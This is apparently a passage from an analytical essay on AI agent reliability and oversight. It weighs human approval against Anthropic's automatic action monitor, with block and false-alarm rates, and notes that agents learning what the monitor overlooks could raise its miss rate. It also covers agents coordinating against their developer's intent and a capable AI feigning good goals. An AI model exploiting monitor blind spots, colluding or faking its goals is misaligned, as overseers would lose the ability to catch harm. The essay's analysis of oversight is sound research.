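An agent would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks that a person finishes within about a minute and a half. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their success rate may fall more slowly than this. But Anthropic found in a study of how people use Claude that it still succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer.

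Running more copies can make up for some of this unreliability. If ten copies independently attempt the 40-hour task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. This helps only if someone can identify the successful attempt, as Bun's tests made possible. It is also immediately clear whether a break-in has succeeded, so an AI that fails most of the time may still be dangerous at tasks of this kind, unless its failed attempts raise an alarm.

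### Human approval of machine work

An organisation can slow its agents to human speed by requiring a person to approve their actions. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A company in an earlier example responded to a similar bottleneck by having people review less.

Having people approve every action would be harder still. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need over 17,000 full-time reviewers. Anthropic uses an automatic monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks afterwards for problems that develop more slowly. It flags about 100,000 records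 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

On Sandberg's account, this seems to be the right kind of response, because it speeds up the controller along with the process. But we can't infer from the number of blocked decisions how many harmful ones got through. Suppose one decision in a million is harmful and the monitor catches 99 per cent of those. It would stop 990 harmful decisions a month and miss 10, and about 20,000 of its blocks would be false alarms. Whether 10 misses are tolerable depends on what they are. The miss rate could also rise quickly if the agents learned what the monitor overlooks, because its mistakes would no longer be random.

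### From today's agents to more capable ones

One case of each is enough to show that agents can translate a large program in days when they have good tests, and that more than a thousand agents can exchange messages even when their developer intends to keep them apart. An argument that requires only these abilities no longer needs the assumption of unlimited computation, storage and bandwidth.

The failures seen in 2026 are weaker evidence about later systems. Sumner's agents stopped erasing one another's work after he changed their instructions, so that friction had little to do with any basic limit on AI. The cost of running a copy may also fall. But signals will still take time to cross the world, and a year-long clinical trial will still take a year. Anyone who argues that a friction will protect people from a far more capable AI has to explain why it will last, and the 2026 failures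 alone are not enough to show that.

It is also hard to learn from these agents what a far more capable system would want. The July incident is a warning that agents may cooperate in ways their developer never intended, but it involved specific models in one test. A more capable system might have better goals, or it might only pretend to have them, as Grace warns.

Much of the evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the automation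 of AI research and considers extreme accelerations difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

The argument from speed also requires knowing how long it takes someone to stop an agent after its first harmful action. Counts of agents and lines of code don't measure this, but developers could measure it with today's agents by running unannounced drills.
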